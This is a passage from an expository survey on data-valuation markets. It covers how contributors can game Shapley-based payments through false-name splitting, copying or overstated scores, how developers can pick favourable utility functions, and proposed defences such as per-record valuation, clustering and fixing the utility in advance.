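By the 1970s, political scientists had described part of this problem as the "paradox of size". Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, measured it for games in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. The Shapley value of such a game, known as the Shapley–Shubik index, is used to measure voting power.

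In their examples, three players have two votes each, so each holds a third of the power. One of them then splits into two players with one vote each. How the split affects the combined power of those two players depends on the quota.

| Votes needed to win | Power before the split | Combined power after it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Splitting helps the manipulator when the quota is six, because every player is then indispensable, as in the data example. When the quota is five, a coalition can win without one of the single-vote players, so splitting halves the manipulator's power. In that case, two single-vote players can double their combined power by merging.

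Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting into two identities can at most double a player's Shapley–Shubik index, but can reduce it by a factor proportional to the number of players. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) extends the upper limit to several large players who may each split into many identities, showing that their combined power never exceeds twice their share of the votes.

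Finding a profitable split can be difficult, but this gives a data market little protection. Aziz and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. However, the problem is easy when the numbers of votes are small, and a manipulator only needs to find one profitable split, which may be far easier than proving that none exists.

The same difficulty arises outside voting. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) collects possibility and impossibility results on allocation rules that withstand merging or splitting. One obstacle to such results is that a table of worths lists what clinic A earns alone and with others, but not what half of clinic A would earn. According to Aziz and colleagues, Yokoo and others dealt with this in 2005 by giving each player a set of skills and assigning worths to sets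 of skills. Data games already have this structure, with records in place of skills, because the utility function can score a model trained on any set of records.

### Shapley shares and false names

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can have both of these properties in every game where adding data never lowers the score:

- it pays every submitted identity exactly its Shapley value in the game as submitted;
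- no contributor can raise its total payment by replacing one honest identity with several.

The example with A and B proves this. The first property requires a payment of 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, which violates the second property. The worths in the example are all 0 or 1, so the two properties conflict even when the rule is restricted to such simple games.

The impossibility theorem's first property already determines every payment, so the theorem shows only that one rule, the Shapley value over accounts, can be manipulated with false names. A rule could avoid this result by using information about who owns the accounts, or by giving up exact Shapley shares over accounts. For example, paying the same amount for every record removes the incentive to divide records among accounts, but it pays as much for useless records as for valuable ones and rewards copying.

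In the two-contributor example, the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, resists splitting better than the Shapley value, but only until the scores are converted into payments. A's Banzhaf value starts at 1/2. If A splits into two accounts, each gets 1/4 and the total stays at 1/2. With three accounts, each gets 1/8 and A's total falls to 3/8. Burnat and Davidson call these scores raw because they haven't been rescaled to match the price. With three accounts for A and one for B, the raw scores add up to only 1/2, although the buyer pays 1. If the market doubles every score to pay out the whole price, A collects 3/4, the same as under the Shapley value.

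### Valuing every record separately

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating individual records, rather than accounts, as the players. It calls a false-name split a shell company attack, because a firm could carry one out by spreading its data across subsidiaries.

Their analysis covers a case where nobody's data are special. All records come at random from the same source, so the expected score of a model depends only on how many records it has. Let a(s) be the amount that one more record adds to this score when the model already has s records. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting one account into two raises its expected total payment if, for every s,

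$$a(s) - a(s+1) \;>\; a(s+1) - a(s+2)$$

Economists call this condition prudence. When each extra record adds less than the one before, prudence means that the additions shrink quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Learning curves often have this shape, so a contributor may gain by splitting their data even if none of it is indispensable.

Suppose a model earns 24 when trained on one batch of records, 36 on two and 42 on three. The batches add 24, 12 and 6. These additions fall by 12 and then by 6, so the condition holds. A owns two batches and B owns one. With one account each, A receives 27 and B receives 15. If A opens a second account and puts one batch in each, the three accounts are interchangeable and receive 14 each, so A's total rises to 28. If the model had earned 24, 40 and 48 instead, the additions would have fallen by 8 each time, and A would have received 32 with either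 one account or two.

The repair removes the advantage of splitting by computing a Shapley value for each record, as if every record belonged to a different person. The market then pays each account the sum of its records' values, called the Faithful Group Shapley Value. If the batches in the example count as records, A receives 28 however many accounts it opens. B receives 14, which is less than the 15 it received under the old rule when both contributors were honest.

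Lee and colleagues justify the method with an axiom they call faithfulness, which requires a group's value to stay the same however the remaining records are grouped. Suppose A splits its account and nobody else changes anything. By faithfulness, every other account keeps its value. By efficiency, the values of all accounts still add up to the same total, so A's accounts together are worth what its single account was. Faithfulness therefore plays the same role when the list of accounts changes as constrained marginality does when the list of players is fixed.

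Summing the individual values is provably the only rule that satisfies both faithfulness and group versions of Shapley's four axioms. The proof uses three ways of grouping the records.

1. Put every record in a group of its own. The four Shapley axioms then give each record its ordinary Shapley value.
2. Keep one group S together and leave every other record alone. By faithfulness the single records keep their values, so by efficiency S receives what is left, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values.
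3. Divide the records outside S into any other groups. By faithfulness, the value of S doesn't change.

The method requires no information about who owns which account, but it assumes a fixed list of records, so contributors can manipulate it by changing how they divide their data into records. If one hospital stores each patient's history as a single record and another stores every visit separately, the second hospital has more players in the game. When several records are valuable only in combination, splitting one of them into smaller pieces raises its owner's share, just as opening more accounts did before. Lee and colleagues take the individual data point as given, so a market that adopts their rule must define what counts as a data point and prevent contributors from choosing their own definition.

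Valuing records separately also takes more computation, because a market may have four contributors and a million records. Lee and colleagues estimate a group's total value directly instead of adding up estimates for each record, which would accumulate their errors. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of n records, and under assumptions about how little one or two records can change the score, the number of evaluations their method needs grows only slightly faster than n. Adding up individual estimates from the best earlier method would need a number of evaluations that grows roughly as n².

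### Splitting the royalties for company logos

Lee and colleagues tested both rules on paying copyright holders whose work trains an image generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image model, on 30 logo images each from Google, Sprite, Vodafone and Starbucks. For each brand, they then generated 20 images with a prompt such as "A logo by Vodafone". They valued a set of training images by the average log-likelihood that a model trained on that set assigned to the generated images, so training images that made the output more likely earned more.

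They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, without changing the images. When each group counted as one player, the split raised each brand's combined royalty share. For the Vodafone prompt, Google and Sprite each got a larger share than Vodafone. The shares based on individual images stayed nearly the same.

The faithful shares are stable because their formula doesn't include the grouping. The experiment showed that the estimates were steady enough for this stability to appear in practice, and that the older rule could change the ranking of the copyright holders. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment was run once, with only two random samples for each quantity, as one sample took nearly 30 hours on the available hardware.

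Grouping also matters when nobody is trying to cheat. In another test, Lee and colleagues used medical data on 442 people with diabetes to ask which age group's records contributed most to a model that predicts how the disease progresses. They grouped people by sex, age, body mass index and combinations of these, then added up the values for each age group. Under the older method, which treats each group as one player, the young, the middle-aged and the old each came first under at least one grouping. The faithful value ranked the young first every time. An auditor using the older method could therefore reach any of three conclusions by choosing which other characteristics to group by.

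Copying remains a problem because a copied record counts as an additional player. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before computing the values, and describe a general defence against both copying and splitting as an open challenge.

### Treating near-identical data as one player

Burnat and Davidson start with the copies. Their quotient semivalue works as follows.

1. The market chooses a unit, such as an example, a document or a file, and collects evidence on which units belong together. The evidence may be identical file contents, a high similarity score, licence data or a record of where the data came from.
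2. It links every pair that the evidence matches. Units connected by a chain of links form a cluster, even if the first and last in the chain don't match each other.
3. It replaces each cluster with a standard version, for instance by keeping one of several identical images, so that repetition can't influence the trained model.
4. It computes the Shapley value or another semivalue with the clusters as players.
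5. It divides each cluster's value among the accounts that contributed to it.

A contributor gains nothing by using false names under this scheme if two conditions hold. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and the contributor's accounts must together receive the same fraction of each cluster's value as a single honest account would. The first condition keeps the game the same, so each cluster's value is unchanged. With the second condition, the contributor's total is then unchanged too. The argument works for any semivalue.

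When the conditions hold only approximately, Burnat and Davidson bound the change in the contributor's total payment by the sum of four errors:

- the extra fraction of its old clusters that the contributor obtains by using more accounts;
- the value of clusters that the manipulation creates, for example because an altered copy no longer matches its original;
- the change in the values of the clusters the contributor already belonged to;
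- the error from estimating the values by sampling.

The bound doesn't cover a manipulation that merges several of a contributor's own clusters into one. It also applies only to payments. If the developer computes payments from cleaned data but trains the final model on everything contributors uploaded, the copies still influence the model.

Burnat and Davidson contrast their method with a rule that values originals and derived versions separately, in an order of priority. That rule requires a trustworthy record of which version came first, whereas clustering can work without one.

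### What happened to the gains in experiments

Burnat and Davidson simulated a market with eight contributors who each held 60 artificial examples, and paid them according to the accuracy of a simple classifier. One contributor split its examples among three accounts, with or without adding copies. The table gives that contributor's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received by acting honestly, averaged over 50 random seeds. Exact copies and slightly altered ones produced the same figures.

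| Payment rule | Disjoint split | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of each account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf value of each account | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Quotient Shapley, records of each example's source | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Quotient Shapley, similarity of at least 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Quotient Shapley, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

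Clustering removed the gain from copying and left the manipulator slightly worse off than an honest contributor. It did nothing about disjoint splits unless the market knew the true owners, because two halves of a dataset may share no examples. The source records didn't help either, because they link an example to its copies but not to other examples from the same owner.

Splitting data into disjoint parts raised the contributor's payment by less than the formula for indispensable contributors predicts, because the examples in this market could partly replace one another. With eight contributors, the formula predicts that using two, three and four accounts multiplies the payment by 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 respectively, while the simulated factors were 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78. Even so, a three-way split raised the payment by 60 per cent without any search for the best division.

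Large markets might reduce this gain. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset whose owner joins a growing number of randomly chosen contributors, with a score that depends smoothly on the mix of data. It proves that the dataset's Shapley value approaches a value proportional to the number of records multiplied by a measure of how usefully the average record differs from the rest of the market's data. This product is a sum over records, so dividing the records between two accounts leaves the total unchanged, but uploading every record twice doubles it.

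These conclusions about manipulation follow from Tamine and colleagues' formula, but their paper doesn't draw them. The formula omits a remainder that shrinks only slightly faster than the main term as contributors join, so splitting could still benefit a contributor in a market of moderate size. The smoothness assumption also excludes the indispensable contributors in the earlier example, whose gain from splitting grows with the size of the market.

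### The cost of merging independent contributors

A market that searches more aggressively for copies will also link unrelated contributors. Suppose it wrongly puts two independent contributors in one cluster and divides the cluster's value equally among the accounts, so each receives half. If one of them opens two more accounts, that contributor holds three of the four and receives three quarters of the value.

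To measure this, Burnat and Davidson started with the true owners and added false links at random. In this test, ordinary Shapley payments let a contributor with near-identical copies increase its payment by a factor of 1.71.

| Chance of a false link between two contributors | Gain from near-identical copies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.89 |
| 40% | 2.46 |

At 20 per cent the defence was already worse than no defence. At 40 per cent the manipulator gained about as much as if the market paid every account equally, which is nearly what happens when most contributors end up in the same cluster. Missing true links did much less damage. When the market missed 40 per cent of them and added no false ones, the gain was only 1.13.

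The harm depends partly on how the market divides a cluster's value among its accounts. A further test, with false links at 20 per cent, compared equal shares with shares proportional to the number of distinct examples each account had contributed. Proportional shares reduced the gain from copies from 1.80 to 1.38 and the gain from disjoint splits from 1.82 to 0.84. They require a fixed rule for deciding who owns an example that several accounts have uploaded.

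The similarity threshold is also hard to choose because the right value depends on the kind of data. With CIFAR-10 photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above kept contributors from gaining by submitting near-identical copies. With news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the altered copies no longer matched their originals and the gain was 1.78. In the artificial market, a loose threshold of 0.85 merged independent contributors, which raised the gain for a disjoint split from 1.60 to 1.84.

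Burnat and Davidson developed a way to predict a safe range of thresholds before any payments are made, using the similarity scores of the data and a simulation of how often contributors would be merged. They tested it on a second set of photographs, STL-10, where it predicted a range of 0.78 to 1.00. Thresholds of 0.80 and higher kept the gain from copying at 1.00, while 0.75 let it rise to 1.70. But ordinary Shapley payments also gave a gain of 1.00 on these photographs, so copying brought no extra payment even without clustering. The test therefore supports the method as a way to avoid harmful merging, but doesn't show that these data needed clustering.

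### Evidence about who owns an account

Similarity can show that two accounts hold the same data, but not whether they belong to the same person. Burnat and Davidson point out that a market receives identical submissions whether one contributor opens two accounts with the same data or two independent contributors upload the same data. To pay these cases differently, the market needs evidence from outside the data, such as identity checks, licences or links between accounts. Collecting this evidence somewhat reduces contributors' privacy.

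The Faithful Group Shapley Value makes disjoint splits pointless without needing evidence of ownership, but it requires an agreed list of genuine records. The quotient method can produce such a list by collapsing copies. However, when the market groups whole accounts into players, the quotient method needs evidence of ownership to deal with disjoint splits.

Burnat and Davidson suggest a combined approach, in which the market first collapses near-identical records into single units, then values each unit separately and pays every account the sum for its units. Dividing the units among more accounts would leave the total unchanged, and copies would create no new units as long as the matching worked. They claim no general guarantee for the combination, and units with several owners would still need a rule for sharing the payment. The approach could also take a lot of computation, because collapsing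 copies hardly reduces the number of players when most of the data are unique. Their experiments relied on having few units.

### When the developer also owns some of the data

Both repairs assume that whoever runs the scheme wants it to work. A developer that contributes its own data has a reason to choose definitions that increase its share. None of the studies above tests this case, but the clinic example can illustrate it. Suppose the developer owns clinic C, which is due 8 of the 48.

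| How the developer defines the players | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clinics | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| C enters as two accounts, both needed | 17.5 | 19.5 | 11 |
| A and C form one cluster and share its value equally | 13.5 | 21 | 13.5 |
| The same cluster, with C under two accounts | 9 | 21 | 18 |

In every row, the worths of the original coalitions are correct and the payments add up to the price. The developer could defend the cluster by saying that A's and C's records are similar, and a slightly lower threshold might make them count as similar under the scheme's own rules. B would have no reason to object, because its payment rises.

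The developer has further advantages over an ordinary contributor. It usually holds the registration data that would reveal false names, so it can check other contributors' accounts while its own go without an independent check. It also receives everyone's uploads and can easily copy them. If the scheme credits a duplicate to whoever submitted it first, the developer may control the timestamps that determine who was first. Under the Faithful Group Shapley Value, it could store its own data in smaller records than other contributors do.

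An auditor can remove much of this freedom by having the parties fix the unit, the similarity threshold and the rule for duplicates before anyone computes a value. The auditor can then recompute the payments with nearby thresholds to see whether the developer's share depends on the one it chose. Finding accounts that the developer secretly controls requires someone other than the developer to verify identities, and settling who uploaded a record first requires a log that the developer can't edit. These measures stop the developer from choosing the list of players, but it may still choose the utility function that scores them, and a contributor with a single verified account can still overstate what its data add.

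## How the choice of utility function redistributes data value

Even with a fixed list of players, someone must decide how to score every subset of the data, including many that nobody would use to train a real product. Analysts can reasonably disagree about those scores, and a developer that runs the valuation can pick the scoring method that favours its own data.

### One model, three valuations

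Suppose contributors A and B supply all the data for a model. The model scores 0 untrained, 0.64 when trained on A's data alone, 0 when trained on B's alone, and 1 when trained on both. A adds 0.64 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.82. B adds 0 if it joins first and 0.36 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.18.

The developer could instead take the square root of every score. This keeps the models in the same order, so anyone choosing a model by its score would still choose the same one. Or the developer could decide that one contributor's data is not enough to train on, and give every model trained on a single contributor's data the score of an untrained model.

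| Utility | A alone | B alone | Both | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.64 | 0 | 1 | 82% | 18% |
| Square roots | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| One dataset is too small | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The buyer gets the same model in all three cases. If the buyer pays $100,000, A's payment can be $50,000, $82,000 or $90,000.

The Shapley value satisfies marginality and reallocation-proofness both before and after taking the square root of the utility, but neither axiom requires the shares to stay the same. Marginality lets them change because the square root changes the marginal contributions, raising what A adds on its own from 0.64 to 0.8 and lowering what B adds to A from 0.36 to 0.2.

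Reallocation-proofness doesn't fix them either. If the group is A alone, its worth changes, and if the group is B alone, its worth stays at 0 but the outsider A's contributions change. The axiom's two conditions hold only for A and B together, and then the axiom only keeps their total at 1. The same reasoning applies when the developer declares single datasets too small.

If a developer could invent the score for each subset of the training data, it could divide the value however it liked. Here the scores come from real models, so the developer has less freedom, but it can still defend each choice of utility function as a modelling decision.

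### Small datasets, rescaled scores and uncertain costs

Diehl and Wilson call a collection of equally defensible utilities an ambiguity set, and they study three kinds.

Building a model settles how the learning algorithm behaves on the full dataset, but a valuation also needs its behaviour on tiny subsets, or coalitions. Diehl and Wilson imagine an analyst who fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression for those subsets, or treat them as uninformative and give them the score of the empty set. The analyst may also inherit a choice from software defaults without noticing. For example, OpenDataVal, a package for comparing valuation methods, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.

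When the utility function has a cut-off, contributors who join before the group reaches it earn nothing, and the one who brings the group up to it earns credit for everything the model has learned by then. Every contributor is equally likely to be the one who does this, so a higher cut-off tends to spread the credit for early learning more evenly, and in the example everyone gets an equal share of it.

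The second kind covers rescaled scores. Any strictly increasing transformation of the score selects the same best model, and some are standard practice. Suppose the 0.64 in the example is a reduction in mean squared error, which falls from 1 to 0.36 with A's data and to 0 with both datasets. If an analyst reports the root mean squared error instead, it falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0. A's data alone are now worth 0.4, and A's share drops from 82 to 70 per cent.

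The most extreme rescalings are close to pass marks, which give 1 to every model at or above a certain score and 0 to the rest. If no subset of the data outscores the full dataset, any increasing rescaling between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of pass marks. The Shapley value is linear, so each contributor's share is the same weighted average of its shares under those pass marks. In the example, a pass mark of up to 0.64 gives A all the value and a higher one gives A half, so no such rescaling can give A less than 50 per cent. An auditor can find the limits on any contributor's share by trying one pass mark for each score that occurs.

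Uncertain costs produce the third kind of ambiguity. A classifier that screens patients makes two types of error, and its usefulness depends on how bad each one is. Diehl and Wilson use a measure called net benefit:

$$\mathrm{NB}(p) = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

T is the rate of true positives, F is the rate of false positives, and p sets how much a false positive lowers utility relative to how much a true positive raises it. At p = 0.5 the two count equally, and at p = 0.6 a false positive counts one and a half times as much.

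Suppose the model trained on A's data has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.16, the model trained on B's data flags nobody, and the model trained on both datasets makes no errors. At p = 0.5, A's model scores 0.64, as before. At p = 0.6, it scores 0.56, and A's share falls to 78 per cent. Changing the cost ratio can change which model scores best, which rescaling the scores cannot do. The ratio also depends on facts about the world, so evidence about what false alarms cost can narrow its range, but such evidence can't settle whether to take a square root.

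### The cost of finding a favourable utility

Diehl and Wilson call a set of candidate utilities gameable if a valuer can find the best one for any chosen group with little more work than valuation already takes. In the exact version, the search may add only polynomially many score evaluations in the number of data points N, which is few compared with the roughly 2^N evaluations generally needed to compute the values themselves.

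There is also an approximate version for values estimated by sampling. The valuer must come within ε of the best achievable outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of evaluations of order

$$\frac{\text{poly}(N)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Diehl and Wilson prove three propositions about the approximate version. In all three, they measure success by the group's total value and assume that scores stay within a fixed range.

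The first case is a fixed list of candidate utility functions. The valuer can compute the values under each and keep the best, so five candidates require about five valuations. This follows almost immediately, but Diehl and Wilson consider such a choice one of the simplest manipulations and one of the hardest to detect, because an honest analyst might have chosen the same utility.

The second covers small coalitions, where the number of candidates can grow very quickly. Three possible treatments for each of ten coalition sizes give 59,049 combinations. But a group's total value is a sum of separate terms for each size, so the valuer can choose the best treatment for each size independently and compare only 30 options.

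The third covers cost ratios, of which there are infinitely many. A group's total value is linear in p/(1 − p), so it is highest at one end of the permitted range, and the valuer need only compare the two ends. The group's share of the payment is a ratio of two linear functions, so it also peaks at an end if the total in the denominator stays positive.

These results show that computing power is no real obstacle to the search. They don't show how much a group can gain, and they don't cover valuers who want to improve a data point's rank instead of a group's total.

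### Changes in payments and rankings

To measure the possible gains, Diehl and Wilson used three classification tasks and two regression tasks, favouring medical and social data. They trained logistic regressions for the classification tasks and ridge regressions, a regularised form of linear regression, for the others. They varied one choice at a time:

- the cut-off below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset;
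- mean squared error or its square root, for the regression tasks;
- the cost ratio, with 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6, for the classification tasks.

Shapley values were scaled so that the average data point received 1, and each point's sensitivity was measured as the gap between its highest and lowest value. In the credit dataset, changing the cut-off moved the median point's value by about 5 times the average, and some points' values by as much as 15 times. Most points in every dataset were sensitive to at least some of the choices of utility function, though a few hardly moved.

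These gaps are between the best and worst cases, so a valuer would gain less by switching from a middling choice. The valuer must also use one utility for all points, so cannot give each its best outcome. To see whether a group could benefit, Diehl and Wilson drew 100 random groups, each with a tenth of the data. The members' gains and losses did not cancel out, so a valuer could raise a group's combined payout.

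Changing the utility also shifted the median point's rank substantially, especially for Shapley values under a new cut-off. In a filter that discards the lowest-valued 10 per cent of the data, the choice of utility determined whether 2 to 5 per cent of all points were kept or discarded, equivalent to two to five points for every ten removed.

Sampling error tends to widen such ranges, because each is the difference between the highest and lowest of several estimates. Tamine, Vono and colleagues limited this problem in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) by using the same random joining orders for every utility. They report independently finding the same sensitivity with a different set of choices.

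Researchers computed Shapley values for 100 training points in each of eight datasets, once with accuracy as the utility function and once with the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision (how many of its positive predictions are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds). For a credit dataset, the Kendall rank correlation between the two sets of values was −0.47, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed ones. Points that ranked high under one measure therefore tended to rank low under the other. For breast-cancer data the correlation was 0.95, so the choice of measure hardly affected the ranking.

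Changing the learning algorithm affected the rankings less than changing the performance measure did. On four datasets, Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the measure but replaced logistic regression with a small neural network. The average Spearman correlation between the two Shapley rankings ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

### Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out

The Banzhaf value depends much less on small coalitions than the Shapley value does. With 100 data points, the Shapley value gives a tenth of its weight to contributions to coalitions of fewer than ten points, while the Banzhaf value gives them almost none. Diehl and Wilson found that changing the cut-off barely affected Banzhaf rankings, but changing the score scale or the cost ratio affected them about as much as it affected Shapley rankings. With only two contributors, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, so A and B would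 get the same three divisions from either.

When Tamine and colleagues replaced accuracy with F1, the Banzhaf value was steadier than the Shapley value in seven of the eight datasets. When they replaced accuracy with log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, the Banzhaf value was steadier in only three. The table gives the rank correlations for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | F1, Shapley | F1, Banzhaf | Log-loss, Shapley | Log-loss, Banzhaf |
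|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic passengers | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

The proposed explanation for the F1 results is that the Banzhaf value emphasises middle-sized coalitions. In the Titanic data, the different measures agree most about contributions to these coalitions. In the breast-cancer data, they agree at every size, so the choice of semivalue makes little difference.

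With 100 contributors and a cut-off of ten, the treatment of small coalitions cannot affect leave-one-out values, which depend only on the full dataset and the subsets that lack one contributor. It does affect them in the two-contributor example, because removing one contributor leaves a single dataset. A and B have leave-one-out values of 1 and 0.36 under the original scores, but both have a value of 1 when single datasets count as untrained.

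Leave-one-out also keeps its ranking under any increasing rescaling, because it ranks contributors by how bad the model is without them, and rescaling doesn't change which model is worse. Shapley rankings can change. Suppose the worths in the earlier three-clinic example were performance scores instead of dollars. The Shapley values are 20 each for A and B and 8 for C. If the developer takes square roots of the scores and scales the total back to 48, B leads A by 21.7 to 20.9. If it squares the scores instead, A leads B by 19 to 18.25. Leave-one-out ranks A first, B second and C third in every case.

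The Shapley ranking can flip because B's data are better than A's on their own but worse when combined with C's. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) identifies a class of utilities for which this cannot happen. In this class, each data point has a fixed weight, and the score depends only on the total weight and rises with it. Data Shapley selects the best data for any such utility, and rescaling the score produces another utility of the same class. Rescaling therefore doesn't affect a buyer who only wants to pick the best data, though it can still change the payments.

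Leave-one-out has serious drawbacks as a payment rule. It lacks efficiency and reallocation-proofness, and it pays nothing to two contributors who hold the same essential records, because the model needs only one copy. In a large dataset, removing a single record may change the score too little to measure. However, leave-one-out needs only N + 1 score evaluations, so an analyst can test many utilities, whether for honest comparison or to find one that gives a preferred result.

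### Test examples and missing values

Diehl and Wilson note that their three kinds of ambiguity are only part of the problem. The developer may also choose the test examples. Suppose 0.64 and 1 are the fractions of 100 test cases that the model trained on A's data and the model trained on both datasets get right, and that a model trained on B's data alone gets none right. The other 36 cases then require both datasets. If the developer drops 18 of those 36, the model trained on A's data gets 64 of the remaining 82 cases right, and A's share rises from 82 to 89 per cent.

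Even random changes to the test examples can shift Shapley values systematically. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added noise to the features of the test examples and left the training data unchanged. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which Shapley values are easy to compute. As the noise increased, the values shrank towards zero and fewer training points kept a positive value. Noise changes which training points lie closest to each test example, and so which ones receive credit for it.

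Shen and colleagues propose a correction that adjusts the spread of the noisy values and the proportion that are positive to match those from the clean examples. On six real datasets, it brought the values much closer to the originals. An auditor would need the clean examples to apply it, and a developer who had added noise on purpose would have no reason to hand them over.

Preparing the training data involves further choices, such as how to handle missing values. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) compared 12 ways of doing this across nine datasets. None of the four valuation methods it tested, which included Shapley estimates, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, kept a stable ranking. In one dataset, the Shapley ranking after deleting incomplete columns had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking after filling the gaps with a statistical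 model. Some of that disagreement may come from sampling. Leave-one-out rankings also changed considerably, so the method's resistance to rescaling doesn't make it robust in general.

Naggita and LaChance warn that data buyers could use such choices to push prices down. But changing how missing values are handled usually changes the finished model too, so an auditor can require the valuation to use the same method as the deployed model. That rule doesn't help with choices about rescaling scores or treating small coalitions, because these don't affect the finished model.

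### Limiting the valuer's choice

The most direct remedy is to agree on a fixed utility function before anyone sees the values. The agreement has to cover the learning algorithm for every size of dataset, the treatment of missing values, the test examples, the score and its scale, the error costs and the semivalue. If it left out only the cut-off, the developer could move A's share from 82 to 50 per cent.

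The parties should agree on the utility function before the contributors deliver their data, because a developer that already holds the data can run valuations privately and then propose the function that suits it. The auditor also needs a way to confirm that the developer used the agreed function.

Naggita and LaChance propose a disclosure document, the DValCard, that records the data, preprocessing, valuation method, performance measure and intended use. It would let contributors see the developer's choices, but not the alternatives the developer tried and rejected. Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough if nothing restricts the utility function.

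Another approach is to report the range of values that different utilities produce. For A, the three utilities in the opening example give 50 to 90 per cent. Diehl and Wilson suggest that their search methods could help find this range, since a procedure that finds the most favourable utility for a group also shows how sensitive the group's value is to that choice. If the valuer stores each sampled model's true-positive and false-positive rates, an auditor can apply new cost ratios or rescale the resulting scores without retraining any models. Only a new learning algorithm or a new way of preparing the data requires new training runs.

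Tamine and colleagues use a single score to summarise how much rankings of data points vary with the choice of performance measure. They approximate many common classification measures as weighted combinations of two basic rates, so that each measure corresponds to a direction in a plane. Their robustness score is the average angle by which the direction must turn before a given number of pairs of data points swap places in the ranking, scaled so that 1 is the most stable result possible. For the credit data and 500 swaps out of 4,950 pairs, the score was 0.08 for the Shapley value and 0.82 for the Banzhaf value. The score is quick to compute once the values are available. But log-loss falls outside this family of measures, so a high score does not rule out the reversals in the log-loss columns above.

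The range also depends on which utilities the analyst considers reasonable. If the analyst accepts every increasing rescaling, A's range widens to between 50 and 100 per cent, which is of little help in setting payments.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the number of hypothetical models. In one of its examples, a dataset adds a to a model's score, and a service that checks the labels then adds γ. Calculating the Shapley value also requires x, the worth of the checking service when it has no data to check, which no record can supply. The dataset receives a + (γ − x)/2 and the service receives (γ + x)/2, so whoever picks x decides the split.

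Zheng and colleagues' method, Asymmetric Data Shapley, groups contributions by their documented order of production. It always adds earlier groups first and averages over joining orders only within a group. The service then receives γ regardless of x. Zheng and colleagues call this property completion invariance, meaning that shares don't depend on coalitions that the documented process never produces.

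The method doesn't protect against changes to the scores that remain. If B's data came after A's in the production process, A would receive 64 per cent and B 36 per cent. Taking square roots of the scores would change the shares to 80 and 20 per cent. Declaring A's dataset too small to train on would give A nothing and B everything, a larger swing than under the ordinary Shapley value. The developer may also keep the records that establish the order, and reversing that order would give A the whole payment. Zheng and colleagues extend the method to report how the shares vary when the evidence supports several orders.

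Diehl and Wilson argue that the fairness axioms matter only if the people affected agree on how to score the hypothetical models. They suggest collective procedures for specifying the utility, or regulatory standards for particular fields. Agreement is much easier before the values are known, since every percentage point that A gains afterwards comes from B. Even if everyone agrees on a familiar measure, it may not suit the purpose. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives a toy case in which scoring by validation accuracy assigns every data point the same Shapley value.

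Money can provide a common standard where it is available. If buyers would pay $64,000 for the model trained on A's data and $100,000 for the one trained on both, the developer has no good reason to take the square roots of those amounts. Diehl and Wilson see promise in revenue-based utilities for this reason, but most models in a valuation never go on sale, so somebody must estimate what they would have earned. Naggita and LaChance conclude that contributors may often be paid more fairly and consistently if the parties set prices in advance, without reference to any model's performance.

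## Contributors who overstate what their data adds

Even with verified accounts and an agreed utility function, somebody still has to measure each coalition's score. In federated learning, the contributors take part in that measurement. Several organisations, called clients, train one model together without handing over their data. Each trains on its own machines and sends results, such as updated model parameters, to a central server that combines them. To score a coalition, the server asks its members to train again without the others, and it cannot see which data they use.

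Suppose a model trained on A's data alone scores 0.4, one trained on B's alone also scores 0.4, and one trained on both scores 0.6. Each contributor's Shapley value is 0.3. If A makes its separate score look like 0.5, its value becomes

$$\phi_A = \frac{0.5 + (0.6 - 0.4)}{2} = 0.35$$

and B's falls to 0.25. A keeps half of any overstatement, at B's expense. The joint model still scores 0.6, so a buyer who tests it will notice nothing.

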